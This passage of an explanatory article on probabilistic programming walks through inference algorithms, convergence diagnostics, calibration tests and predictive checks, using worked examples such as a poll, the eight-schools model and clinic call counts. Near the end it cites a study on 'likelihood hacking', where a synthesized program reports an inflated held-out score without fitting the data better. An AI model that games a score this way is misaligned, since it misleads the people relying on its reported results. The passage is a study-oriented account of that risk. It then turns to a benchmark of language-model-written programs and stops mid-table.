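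ProbLog belongs to a different tradition, probabilistic logic, in which a program consists of facts and rules. A complete model of two coins, from the tutorial ProbLog's *Tossing coins*, takes three lines:

```
0.5::heads1.
0.6::heads2.
twoHeads :- heads1, heads2.
```

The first coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.6. The last line means that `twoHeads` is true if both `heads1` and `heads2` are. ProbLog gives `twoHeads` a probability of 0.3. If the user adds the evidence that the coins did not both land heads, the probability of heads drops to about 0.29 for the first coin and 0.43 for the second.

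ProbLog's notation may be the easiest for an outsider to follow when every unknown is either true or false, but some of its conventions are hard to guess. Facts are independent unless a rule connects them. When two rules have the same conclusion, either can make it true, which raises its probability. For example, if one rule makes `someHeads` true when `heads1` is true and another does so for `heads2`, `someHeads` has a probability of 0.8. A reader who expected the later rule to replace the earlier one would say 0.6. ProbLog is a poor fit for the eight schools, where every unknown is continuous.

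### What the text leaves out

In all these languages, a program can depend on assumptions that don't appear in its code. The simplest are defaults. If someone deletes `mu ~ normal(0, 5)` from the eight-schools program, Stan still runs, but it substitutes a flat prior over all real numbers, which is called improper because its probabilities cannot add up to one. The average effect rises from about 4.4 points to 7.8, and school A's effect from 6 to 9, because the deleted prior had been holding the estimates down. The Stan Development Team's *Stan User’s Guide* accepts improper priors as long as the posterior is proper, and Baudart and colleagues found at least one missing prior in 60.7% of the official examples. They think these omissions were deliberate, but a reader can't tell that from the code.

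Authors also rewrite models to help the software. The eight-schools program as written above is hard for sampling algorithms to handle, so many people use an equivalent form that draws a vector called `eta` from a standard bell curve and defines `theta` as `mu + tau * eta`. The posterior for the schools is the same, but the program now has eight more quantities that mean nothing to a teacher. The Stan Development Team recommends a more drastic change for many regression models. The program converts the table of predictors into a new table whose columns are uncorrelated, infers coefficients for those columns, and converts them back into coefficients for the original predictors. Predictions do not change and the software often runs much faster, but a reader has to follow some matrix algebra to find the effect of one predictor.

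The program does not show how the data were produced or whether they are correct. The 28 points for school A came from an earlier regression that adjusted for students' scores on a preliminary test, and a reader who doubts that adjustment will find nothing about it in the program. The data can also contain plain mistakes. In *7 1/2 Schools*, Bob Carpenter (2026) reports an error in his own ten-year-old teaching example for Stan, which uses a famous dataset of 18 baseball players. One row combined Billy Williams's record with Walt Williams's batting average. Carpenter had imported the mistake with a published dataset. Reading the model more carefully would not have revealed it, and a colleague found it only when she compared the numbers with the original 1975 paper.

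The hardest omissions to notice are variables the modeler never considered. The eight-schools program leaves out how many hours of coaching students received, who taught them and how many dropped out. If longer courses worked better, the program would treat that pattern as random variation between schools and still pull the estimates together. An education researcher might notice within minutes that the hours are missing, while a programmer who understood every line might miss it.

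## Computing what the data imply

An education researcher could accept every line of the eight-schools program and still not know what it implies for school A. Bayes' rule defines the answer, but it involves the marginal likelihood, an integral that has a formula for the poll but for few other models. Van de Meent and colleagues regard this integral as the crux of Bayesian inference.

Software can usually avoid computing the integral by taking many random draws from the posterior, which are enough to answer most questions. The fraction of draws with a vote share above one half estimates the leader's chance of winning, and the same draws can be used to estimate the average share or the chance of a landslide. With 1,000 independent draws, the typical error in the poll's 0.579 is about 0.016, and getting the third decimal place right takes about a million draws.

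### Trying every possibility

If the unknowns can take only a limited number of values, a computer can list every combination, a method called exact enumeration. ProbLog's two coins have four outcomes: both heads (probability 0.3), only the first heads (0.2), only the second heads (0.3) and neither (0.2). The evidence that they did not both land heads removes the first outcome and leaves a total probability of 0.7. A reader can check by hand that the first coin therefore landed heads with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the second with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

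But every extra unknown multiplies the length of the list. Allowing just 100 values for each of the ten unknowns in the eight-schools model gives 10²⁰ combinations, which would take a computer about 3,000 years at a billion per second. A six-character Captcha made of letters and digits has 57 billion possible strings, before the program considers how each one might be distorted. When each unknown affects only a few others, software can shorten the work by summing over one unknown at a time, but many models have no such structure.

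### Discarding and weighting

Staton's run-and-discard method for the poll is called rejection sampling. Every run it keeps is an exact, independent draw from the posterior, and a newcomer can quickly understand why.

One run in 101 survives if only the count of votes has to match, but the four-line program actually observes the answers one by one. If a run has to reproduce their exact order, it survives with a probability equal to the marginal likelihood:

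51! × 49! / 101! ≈ 10⁻³¹

At a billion runs per second, a computer would produce a match about once every 300 trillion years. The order in the poll doesn't matter, so a single count is enough, but few datasets can be reduced that far. With continuous data, such as school A's 28 points, an exact match has probability zero.

Importance sampling keeps every run and weights it by its likelihood. Suppose four runs of the poll program draw these vote shares:

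| Vote share | Weight, relative to a share of 0.51 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.00007 |
| 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.0000000008 |

The leader wins in the last two runs, which hold 0.19 of the total weight of 0.68, so the estimated chance of winning is 0.28. This estimate is poor because two of the four draws have almost no weight. With more draws, it rises to 0.58. Statisticians measure the precision lost to uneven weights with the effective sample size, the number of independent posterior draws that would give the same precision. For the poll, 1,000 weighted draws have an effective sample size of about 175, while rejection sampling would keep about ten of the 1,000.

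The advantage disappears as the number of unknowns grows. In a program with ten separate elections and a poll for each, a run is useful only if all ten guessed shares fit their polls. The effective fraction of draws then falls to 0.175¹⁰, or about one in 37 million.

### Taking small steps

Metropolis-Hastings avoids guessing from scratch. It starts somewhere and repeatedly proposes a move to a new value, usually nearby. Chok, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Interact, Sample*, give the standard rule for the probability of accepting a move from a to b:

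min{ 1, [p(b) / p(a)] × [q(a | b) / q(b | a)] }

Here p is the posterior density, and q(b | a) is the density with which the algorithm proposes b when it is at a. If the algorithm rejects the move, it records a again. It never has to compute the marginal likelihood, which cancels because it appears in both p(b) and p(a).

Take a step in the poll from a share of 0.50 to 0.55. If moves in the two directions are equally likely to come up as proposals, the second bracket is 1. The prior is flat, so only the likelihood matters:

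(0.55/0.50)⁵¹ × (0.45/0.50)⁴⁹ = 1.1⁵¹ × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 129.1 × 0.00573 ≈ 0.74

The algorithm accepts this step with probability 0.74 and always accepts the reverse step. Steps in the two directions are equally frequent only if the chain spends 0.74 times as long near 0.55 as near 0.50, and 0.74 is the ratio of the posterior densities at those values. The same argument holds for every pair of values, so in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

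The algorithm can take a very long time to produce accurate results. Consecutive draws resemble each other, so thousands of them may be only as informative as a few dozen independent ones. The algorithm accepts almost all tiny steps, but they barely change the values, and it accepts a leap from 0.50 to 0.70 only about once in 2,600 attempts. With many unknowns, a random change to all of them nearly always makes the fit worse, so the steps must be small.

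### Using the slope

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the log posterior density, its slope in each direction, to choose its moves. It treats the current values as the position of a puck on a surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. For each new draw, it gives the puck a random push and simulates the slide in a series of short "leapfrog" steps.

In the poll, the slope at share v is 51/v − 49/(1 − v). Suppose the puck starts at 0.45, where the slope is 24.2, with a random momentum of 0.5 and a step size of 0.03. The algorithm adds half a step's worth of slope to the momentum, giving 0.5 + 0.015 × 24.2 = 0.864. It moves the share by 0.03 × 0.864, to 0.476, and then adds another half step's worth of slope, measured at the new position. Repeating this gives:

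| Step | Vote share | Slope | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 24.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 13.7 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.514 | −1.6 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.551 | −16.5 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.573 | −25.6 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.572 | −25.1 | −0.42 |

The puck crosses most of the plausible range in four steps and then turns back. Sliding further would waste effort by retracing the path. The No-U-Turn sampler, or NUTS, detects the turn, stops, and picks one of the visited points as the next draw, so users don't have to choose a path length. Its rule for picking the point also corrects the small errors that come from using steps of finite size. (Real software would run this on the logarithm of the odds, v/(1 − v), so that no step could leave the range from 0 to 1.)

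Using the slope adds little when there is a single unknown, since a random jump of the right size would do nearly as well. It helps more with many unknowns, because the slope shows how to change all of them together. *Going NUTS with ADVI* (2026) compares methods on Prophet, Facebook's forecasting model. A million Metropolis-Hastings draws took 7,142 seconds and had not converged to the posterior. NUTS converged by the same standard after 550 draws, which took 87 seconds.

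NUTS can require more computation than Metropolis-Hastings to reach the same effective sample size. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) compared the two on models of physical materials. The effective sample size was about half the number of draws for NUTS and 1.5–3% of the number of draws for Metropolis-Hastings. But each NUTS draw required running the physical model many times, while each Metropolis-Hastings draw required one run. As a share of model runs, the effective sample size was only 0.25–0.4% for NUTS, against 1.5–3% for Metropolis-Hastings.

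A slope exists only for continuous quantities, which is why Stan does not allow yes-or-no unknowns such as `delivered`. Differences in scale cause another problem. *Preconditioning Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by minimizing Fisher Divergence* (Seyboldt, Carlson and Carpenter, 2026) gives the largest stable leapfrog step. For a bell curve, it is twice the standard deviation in the narrowest direction, or about 0.1 in the poll. If the same program had another unknown with a standard deviation of 50, the puck would need hundreds of steps to cross that unknown's range. Stan allows at most 1,024 steps per draw by default. To reduce the problem, it estimates the scale of each unknown during a warm-up period and then rescales them all.

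A single rescaling cannot help when the width itself varies, as in the eight-schools model. When `tau` is 5, the true effects can spread over many points, but when `tau` is 0.1, they must all lie within a fraction of a point of each other. This gives the posterior the shape of a funnel, and a step size that suits the wide part is far too large for the narrow part. Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *posteriordb* that random-walk Metropolis and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both fail to sample the standard test funnel in finite time, although theory guarantees that they eventually would. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) recommends rewriting such models in "non-centered" form, which for the eight schools is the version with the extra vector `eta`.

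### Following a population

Sequential Monte Carlo brings in the data gradually and works with many guesses, called particles. For the poll, it might start with 1,000 vote shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the first respondent names the leader, each particle gets a weight equal to its share, so a particle at 0.9 counts nine times as much as one at 0.1. The algorithm then draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, which tends to copy good guesses and drop poor ones, and moves on to the next answer.

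Copying never creates new values, so after many answers the population could consist of a few shares repeated hundreds of times. Most implementations therefore resample only when the weights are very uneven, and then move the particles apart with a few Metropolis-Hastings steps.

The method also yields the marginal likelihood. The average weight at each stage estimates how probable the next answer was, given the earlier ones. This probability is 1/2 for the first respondent's answer. If that person named the leader, the probability that the second does too is 2/3. Multiplying all 100 averages gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood of 10⁻³¹, which is too small for rejection sampling to estimate in practice.

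Sequential Monte Carlo works best on problems that unfold in sequence. Staton shows an example by Lew and colleagues in which the program's random draws come from a language model, which writes text in fragments of words. The task is to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Only forbidding fragments that break the rule leads to dead ends such as "mortg", which is within the limit but can't be completed without exceeding it. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several partial sentences going and favors those that can continue over those that have reached a dead end.

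Working out what the data imply takes a lot of computation when the model includes a large simulation. *A Black Box Variational Inference Scheme for Inverse Problems* (2025) used 512 particles to get a reference answer for one physics-based model. This took about 104 hours with 128 simulations running in parallel.

### Fitting a simpler curve

Variational inference turns the problem into a search. The user or the software picks a family of simple distributions, such as normal curves, and an optimizer looks for the member q closest to the posterior p. "Closest" usually means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence:

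KL(q, p) = ∫ q(z) log[ q(z) / p(z) ] dz

The divergence between the approximation q and the posterior is zero only when the two distributions match. The unknown marginal likelihood adds the same constant to the divergence for every q, so the optimizer can ignore it. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the poll's posterior gives a 0.579 chance of winning, matching the exact answer to three decimal places.

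The main attraction of variational inference is speed. In *Going NUTS with ADVI*, the most common automated version, ADVI, finished in about 15 seconds. *Heterogeneous Variational Inference for Markov Degradation Hazard Models* (2026) reports that ADVI was 15 times faster than NUTS, which took 7 hours and 40 minutes, and that the two sets of estimates had a correlation above 0.99. That correlation does not show that the two methods agree on the uncertainty, which variational inference tends to get wrong.

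This happens because the formula penalizes q heavily for putting probability where p has almost none, and only lightly for missing places where p has some. The most common family, which also needs the least computation, treats the unknowns as independent. If two unknowns have a bell-shaped posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the best approximation in that family gives each a standard deviation 44% as large as the true one, so the estimates look more precise than the model supports.

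When the posterior has two peaks, the approximation may cover only one. Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026), in *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, tested a distribution between 0 and 1 with two equal peaks, one near each end. The software's approximation covered one peak or the other depending on its starting point, so two users with the same program and data could report values near opposite ends of the range.

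Andersen and colleagues also tested the default settings of three Python libraries on problems simple enough to have exact answers. On a one-dimensional bell curve, PyMC overestimated the standard deviation by about 5%, and millions of further iterations did not remove the error. An error of that size would barely change the leader's chance of winning the poll but would raise the chance of a share above 60% from 3.4% to 4.1%. Changing the optimizer, or averaging 100 random draws per step instead of one, fixed the error. These tests used PyMC 5.25.1, the latest version in October 2025, so the current defaults may differ.

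TensorFlow Probability failed more seriously. By default, it fitted a normal curve to a quantity limited to the range from 0 to 1 without first converting that quantity to an unlimited scale. On a beta distribution, the same family as the poll's posterior, the fitted curve drifted outside that range. The optimizer's score became "not a number", but the library returned an answer without raising an error.

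Choosing a better optimizer is hard. *Large-scale empirical tuning and comparison of default optimizers for variational inference* (Campbell, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) compares 56 optimizers on 1,092 problems, using about 15 years of processor time. The best single optimizer came first on only about 7% of the problems, and most optimizers failed on more than 20% of at least one type of problem. Running five in parallel and keeping the best result was reliable. The comparison covers how well each optimizer found the best available curve, but a user also needs that curve to be close to the posterior.

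Pathfinder, a newer variational method in Stan, climbs towards a peak and fits normal curves along the way. Magnusson and colleagues describe a test on 20 models in which it needed the least computation. The simplest form of ADVI had more than twice Pathfinder's error on eight of them. But on a basketball model with several peaks, ADVI's error was less than a tenth of Pathfinder's, because the randomness in ADVI's search helped it escape minor peaks. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) found that Pathfinder was about ten times faster than sampling on the paper's own model, with no visible loss of quality.

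### Costs and failures on a shared collection

Results on one model at a time say little about how an algorithm will handle the next. The posteriordb collection was built for broader tests and contains 147 posteriors, most of them written in Stan. Chok and colleagues compared twelve samplers on 45 of these. The table shows four of the samplers, with the typical number of slope calculations per effective draw for whichever unknown was hardest to estimate:

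| Sampler | Slope calculations per effective draw | Models where it failed to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Stan's default NUTS | 72.8 | 0 |
| Stan's NUTS, also adjusting for correlations | 9.6 | 1 |
| Stan's NUTS, rescaled using the curvature at the peak | 4.3 | 1 |
| Chok and colleagues' best sampler | 1.9 | 0 |

The posterior means from all twelve agreed to within 0.04 standard deviations on every model, and the standard deviations agreed to within 1%. Stan's default needed the most computation but converged on all 45 models, including a stiff model of how the body eliminates a drug, on which the two faster Stan settings failed.

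These 45 models give a flattering picture. Each has a trusted reference answer, which Magnusson and colleagues generally computed with Stan's own NUTS, so the selection favors models that NUTS could already solve. Chok and colleagues also left out two posteriors, including that of the eight-schools program in its original form, because no optimizer could find their peaks.

Seyboldt and colleagues began with nearly the whole collection. They tested nutpie, a sampler that uses the slopes from warm-up draws to rescale the unknowns. It was faster than Stan by a median factor of 1.3, and a version that also handles correlations was faster by a median factor of 4. At the settings they used, 11 models were exceptionally slow and no sampler converged on another 21. They excluded these models, roughly a fifth of the collection, which left 114. More careful tuning or a rewritten model would make some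 of the excluded cases workable.

The 11 slow models included four versions of a COVID-19 model from Imperial College, a model of the 1988 American election, two small neural networks and two models of the topics in *Pride and Prejudice*. Even these models are tiny by the standards of modern AI. To scale probabilistic programs the way neural networks have scaled, researchers will need much better inference algorithms, or models whose structure makes inference easier.

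### Letting the user write part of the algorithm

A person who knows the model can often see a shortcut that general software misses. Gen, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2019, lets users write such shortcuts as programs, an approach called programmable inference. For example, a user can write a program that proposes new values, and Gen computes the densities and the acceptance probability, which are tedious to work out by hand and easy to get wrong.

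For the poll, a user who expects a close race could write this in readable pseudocode:

```
repeat:
    new_share = sample(beta(5, 5))
    accept or reject new_share
```

The user writes the line with "sample", and Gen does the calculation behind the line below it. This proposal no longer gives all shares the same probability. It is about 1.04 times as likely to suggest 0.50 as 0.55, so the second bracket in the Metropolis-Hastings rule is 1.04. The probability of accepting a step from 0.50 to 0.55 becomes 0.74 × 1.04 = 0.77. If the user proposed from Beta(52, 50), the exact posterior, the two brackets would cancel and Gen would accept every proposal.

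Users can also combine algorithms. In the version of the eight-schools model where some schools may never have delivered their coaching, one update could enumerate the two possible values of `delivered` for each school, and another could use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for the effects. The user would not need to do the algebra that Stan requires. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* extends the idea by letting users also write the approximating family and the objective as programs.

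The drawback is that users have a second program to check. A poor proposal normally just wastes time, but one that can never reach part of the posterior gives a wrong answer. If a user started with a share below 0.5 and proposed only shares below 0.5, the program would calculate the leader's chance of winning as zero. The model would be as readable as before, but reading it would not reveal the mistake, which would be in the proposal.

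### Limits proved in theory

Could a better algorithm handle every model? Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which are models that link a finite set of unknowns in a graph. This means that a fast method for all such networks would also solve a huge range of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard as well. A short program conveys the idea:

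```
switches = 50 fair coin flips
solved = the switches satisfy every rule of a puzzle
rare = 100 more fair coin flips all land heads
observe(solved or rare)
return solved
```

If the puzzle has no solution, the probability of `solved` is zero. If it has at least one, random switch settings solve it with probability at least 2⁻⁵⁰. That is far more than the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for `rare`, so the probability of `solved` is almost exactly 1. A fast inference algorithm guaranteed to be within 0.4 of the correct probability could therefore be used to determine quickly whether the puzzle has a solution.

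Ackerman, Freer and Roy showed in 2011 that some conditional distributions cannot be computed, however much time is available. They constructed a program that draws two numbers, each of which a computer can generate to any accuracy. No algorithm can compute the distribution of one given the other, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any given computer program will ever stop, which Turing proved impossible.

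These results rule out a universal solver with guaranteed speed or accuracy, but they don't show that inference is hard for any particular model that people want to use. Inference for the poll takes a fraction of a second. Dagum and Luby later gave an efficient approximation for networks with few observations and no probabilities very close to zero. Ackerman, Freer and Roy proved that the conditional distribution is computable when the observation includes suitably smooth, independent noise, as the estimates in the eight-schools model do. Neural networks face a similar barrier. Finding weights that fit a set of examples perfectly is NP-hard even for very small networks, yet engineers train large ones successfully.

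The theorems matter more for an AI system that writes its own models. A statistician can simplify a model that won't run, but the AI system has to reason about whatever situation it meets, so it has less control over how hard the problems are. It would have to restrict the models it considers or accept approximations with no guarantee of accuracy.

### How much of the answer a reader can follow

The eight-schools program has four lines of assumptions, but a standard Stan run involves roughly a quarter of a million slope calculations (four chains of 2,000 iterations, with about 32 calculations per iteration). Nobody can follow them all, and reading a few hundred would not help, because each depends on random pushes that don't correspond to anything about schools or coaching. A neural network trained to do the inference would be no easier to follow.

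The program still has an advantage over a typical neural network because it defines the correct answer independently of the algorithm. A skeptic can solve the same model with a different algorithm and compare the results, as Chok and colleagues did with twelve. If a typical network gives a 61% chance of winning, a skeptic can't check the figure this way, because the network doesn't define a posterior for a second algorithm to approximate.

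But someone has to make that comparison, because a readable model can still give a misleading answer, as it did for the user whose normal curve had drifted out of range and the one who saw a single peak where there were two. Readable programs can also be harder to compute reliably. In Seyboldt and colleagues' test, no sampler converged on 21 of the posteriors, including the one from the original eight-schools program, while the less readable version with `eta` works. A team that wants both a readable model and a trustworthy answer may have to keep both versions and show that they define the same posterior.

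## Checking the computation and the model

A readable program can still lead to a wrong answer in two ways. The algorithm may fail to find the model's posterior, or it may find the posterior of a model that does not fit the world. An education researcher who doubts the 6-point estimate for school A needs to know whether the eight-schools program implies that estimate and whether its bell curves and independent errors suit real schools. These questions need different checks, and a program can pass one and fail the other.

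### Did the algorithm find the posterior?

The usual check on a sampling algorithm is to run it several times from different starting points and see whether the runs agree. Each run is a chain. The standard measure of agreement, R-hat, compares the spread of all the draws together with the spread inside each chain. The software first cuts every chain in half, so that a chain that drifts will disagree with itself. With N draws in each half,

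R-hat = √( [ W × (N − 1)/N + B/N ] / W )

where W is the average variance within the halves and B/N is the variance of their means. R-hat is close to 1 when all the halves cover the same distribution.

Suppose the poll program runs four chains. In two of them, both halves average a vote share of 0.50, and in the other two, both halves average 0.52. The draws within each half have the correct standard deviation of 0.049. R-hat is then about 1.02. The gap matters because the lower pair of chains would give the leader a 50% chance of winning, while the upper pair would give 66%. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains and trusting the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01. These draws fail that test but would have passed under the older limit of 1.1.

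They also corrected a flaw in the R-hat formula. In one of their simulations, one chain had only a third of the variance of the other three, but the traditional R-hat stayed near 1 because the chains' means were similar. Their version replaces the draws with their ranks, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and repeats the comparison using each draw's distance from the median. The second comparison detects a chain that stays near the middle of the distribution.

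Chains can agree and still contain too little information. For correlated draws, the effective sample size is

ESS = S / (1 + 2 Σ ρₜ)

Here S is the total number of draws and ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If the correlation is 0.9 for neighbors, 0.81 two steps apart and so on, the sum is 9, and 4,000 draws have an effective sample size of only about 210. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size above 400 from four chains combined. They calculate it separately for the center of the distribution and for its 5% and 95% points, because estimating an average accurately can take far fewer draws than estimating the ends of an interval.

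Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provides one more warning, the divergent transition. Stan records one when the surface bends too sharply for the step size and the simulated puck goes far off course. A cluster of them marks a region that the algorithm cannot explore properly, so the draws will underrepresent it. Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* says that even a few divergences are unsafe to ignore in final results. It sets a looser standard for early drafts, where an R-hat below 1.1 and an effective sample size above 20 are often enough to show whether a model deserves more work.

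An algorithm can meet all these limits and still fail. If a posterior has two distant peaks and every chain starts near the same one, the chains can agree with each other but all miss the other peak.

### The eight schools in two forms

Statisticians call the original eight-schools program the centered form, and the version with the extra vector `eta` the non-centered form. A case study from Stan runs each form in a single chain of 10,000 draws:

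| | Centered | Non-centered |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat for `tau` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effective sample size for `tau` | 376 | 6,083 |
| Divergent transitions | 299 | 26 |
| Divergent transitions with smaller steps | About as many | 0 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval for `tau` | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Mean effect at school A | 6.2 | 6.2 |

R-hat gives no warning here, partly because with a single chain it can only compare parts of that chain with each other. The divergences in the centered run do indicate a problem, and they persist when the steps shrink. The 26 divergences in the non-centered run were false alarms, scattered at random, and slightly smaller steps removed them. With four chains and cautious settings, Vehtari and colleagues found that the centered form gave effective sample sizes for `tau` of 67 in the center of the distribution and 82 in the tails, far below the threshold of 400. The non-centered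 form met every threshold.

The cause is the funnel. The largest stable leapfrog step for school A's effect is about 9.5 when `tau` is 5 but only about 0.2 when `tau` is 0.1. Stan fixes one step size during warm-up, and that step is too large for the funnel's narrow neck, so the simulated path goes off course there. Smaller steps let the sampler go deeper, but the neck keeps narrowing. In the non-centered form, the sampler works with `eta`, whose entries each have a standard deviation of about 1 whatever `tau` is. The program multiplies by `tau` afterwards, so the sampler doesn't have to enter the neck.

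How misleading the centered run is depends on the question. School A's average effect is the same in both runs, but only 2.5% of the centered run's draws for `tau` are below 0.67, compared with roughly 14% of the non-centered run's. Someone who wanted to know whether the courses differed at all would get a misleading answer from the centered program, which is the more readable one, even though its four lines of assumptions contain no mistakes.

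### Testing the algorithm on simulated data

Real data come without a known right answer, but a generative model can produce data that have one. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned this into a general test. For the poll, it would run as follows:

1. Draw a "true" vote share from the prior.
2. Simulate a poll of 100 voters with that share.
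3. Give the simulated poll to the algorithm and take, say, nine independent draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the nine are below the true share. This count, the rank, lies between 0 and 9.
5. Repeat many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the algorithm is correct, the true share and the nine draws all come from the same distribution given the simulated poll, so the true share is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The same holds for any model with a proper prior and for any single quantity calculated from its unknowns.

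The shape of the plot helps identify the fault. Suppose an approximation gives standard deviations 44% as large as they should be, as the variational approximation to two correlated unknowns does. The true value would then fall below all nine draws about 26% of the time and above all nine another 26%, instead of 10% each, which makes the plot U-shaped. A hump in the middle means the computed posteriors are too wide, and a slope means they are too high or too low. Talts and colleagues ran the test on the eight schools with 10,000 simulated datasets and found that the centered form gave values of `tau` that were too large, while the non-centered form showed no bias.

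The test also catches coding mistakes, such as a prior in the program that differs from the one the modeler meant to use. It needs many simulated datasets, because even a correct posterior sometimes puts little probability near the true value. Fitting the model to all of them takes a lot of computation, although the fits can run in parallel.

An algorithm that ignored the data and returned the prior would pass the original version of simulation-based calibration, since the true value and the draws would both come from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) detects such an algorithm by also ranking quantities that involve the data, especially the likelihood. True values tend to fit their own simulated data better than random draws from the prior do, so the ranks become uneven. The prior may also generate datasets quite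 unlike the real one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the test to check whether inference works for the observed data.

All these versions simulate data from the model itself. They can show that the algorithm would be right if the model were true, but they give no evidence that the model is true.

### Does the model fit the data?

Predictive checks address that question by simulating data and comparing them with reality. A prior predictive check does this before the model is fitted to any data. In an example from Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, each football team has a scoring rate with a very wide prior that a textbook recommends as uninformative. The prior's average rate is 50,000 goals per match. In 20 simulated matches between two teams, the smallest winning margin was 66 goals and the largest was 29,889. A reader might miss the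 problem in the code `gamma(0.5, 0.00001)`, but anybody who has watched football can see that those scores are unrealistic.

A posterior predictive check draws parameter values from the posterior, uses them to simulate a dataset the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. The modeler then picks a statistic and finds the share of simulated datasets in which it is at least as large as in the real one. A share near 0 or 1 is a sign that the model does not reproduce that aspect of the data. Values in between have no exact interpretation, because even a correct model does not make all of them equally likely.

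Suppose a clinic counts its emergency calls each day. The obvious model is a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate:

```
lambda ~ exponential(0.2);   // average calls per day
y ~ poisson(lambda);
```

A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so a mean of 5 implies a standard deviation of about 2.2. Stan's guide fits this model to artificial counts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, as might happen if calls came in waves. The fitted model reproduces the mean well, with 49% of the simulated datasets having a mean at least as high as that of the original counts. But none had a standard deviation as large. The spread is a real test of the model because no separate parameter controls it, while the mean is a poor test because `lambda` adjusts to match it.

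The usual remedy is a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the spread. Held-out predictive density measures how much it helps. The modeler fits both models to part of the data and calculates the probability that each gives to the rest:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ (1/S) Σₛ p(yᵢ | θₛ) ]

The inner sum averages over S posterior draws θₛ, and the outer sum averages over n new observations yᵢ. With both averages fixed at 5 for simplicity, and a negative binomial with a standard deviation of 5.5, three new days might give:

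| Calls on a new day | Poisson probability | Negative binomial probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.067 |
| 12 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| Average logarithm | −4.14 | −2.82 |

The Poisson model does better on the typical day and much worse on the other two. Over many observations, no model can beat the true distribution on this score, so it penalizes both vague and overconfident predictions. When data are scarce, modelers often leave out one observation at a time and predict it from the rest. *RefineStat* (2025) sets out the usual order of work, in which modelers compare held-out scores only after the models pass the convergence and posterior predictive checks. The score is also only as reliable as the density used to compute it. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can report an inflated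 score without fitting the data any better.

### Two hundred faulty programs

*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how many modeling errors these checks catch. It uses 20 pairs of programs, each with a correct version and a faulty one. The faulty programs all compile and run, but they contain 14 kinds of error, including a wrong likelihood, a missing variable and an impossible prior, across 10 families of models. Each pair has ten random datasets, which makes 200 cases.

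A program failed the combined check if R-hat reached 1.05, if there were more than 15 divergences, or if a posterior predictive share was within 0.01 of either extreme. It also failed if its held-out score fell more than 0.15 below the correct program's. In practice nobody has the correct program, so Xu and colleagues also tried substitutes for it:

| Check | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
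| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| R-hat and divergences alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| All checks that need no comparison program | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a simple standard regression for comparison | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus the best of a small library of standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and the correct program's held-out score | 88% | 2% |

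The realistic range is therefore 62% to 78%. Unit tests scored zero because they checked only whether a program ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape, and every program in the benchmark did. Simulation-based calibration did no better than its false-alarm rate, as expected from how it works, because most of the faulty programs were internally consistent.

In 14 of the 20 pairs, the fault was one that a competent programmer could not find by reading the code without the data. The Poisson line for the clinic is an example. It is a standard way to model counts, and whether it is a mistake depends on how much the calls vary from day to day. With the correct program for comparison, the checks caught 93% of these invisible faults. (One of them was the centered form of a hierarchical model, which is strictly a fault of computation.)

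A reader can learn from a program that the model assumes a variance equal to the mean, but needs data to check whether that is true. The reader can still see from the program which statistic to test and which line to change. A neural network can also be scored on held-out data, but a poor score does not point to a particular weight. For the programs, a simple rule that matched failed checks to kinds of error identified the right kind 61% of the time, and about three-quarters of the time when it was allowed two answers.

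Reading the code also reveals errors that the checks miss. Some of the faulty programs set a probability or a rate equal to a formula that can produce any number, without the usual conversion. A programmer can see this mistake, but the checks caught only 26% of such cases because the simulated data often looked right anyway.

### What happens when a faulty program passes its tests

To see whether such faults occur in practice, Xu and colleagues asked nine language models to write 45 programs each from neutral descriptions of a task. Of the programs that ran, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) were misspecified, judged by comparing their scores on held-out data with that of a program known to be correct. None of the nine is among today's leading models, so the rate may have fallen.

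They then tested which kinds of feedback helped language models to repair faulty programs. One experiment used planted faults that were invisible in the code, and another used the misspecified programs that the models had written themselves:

| Feedback to the writer | Planted faults repaired | Own faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
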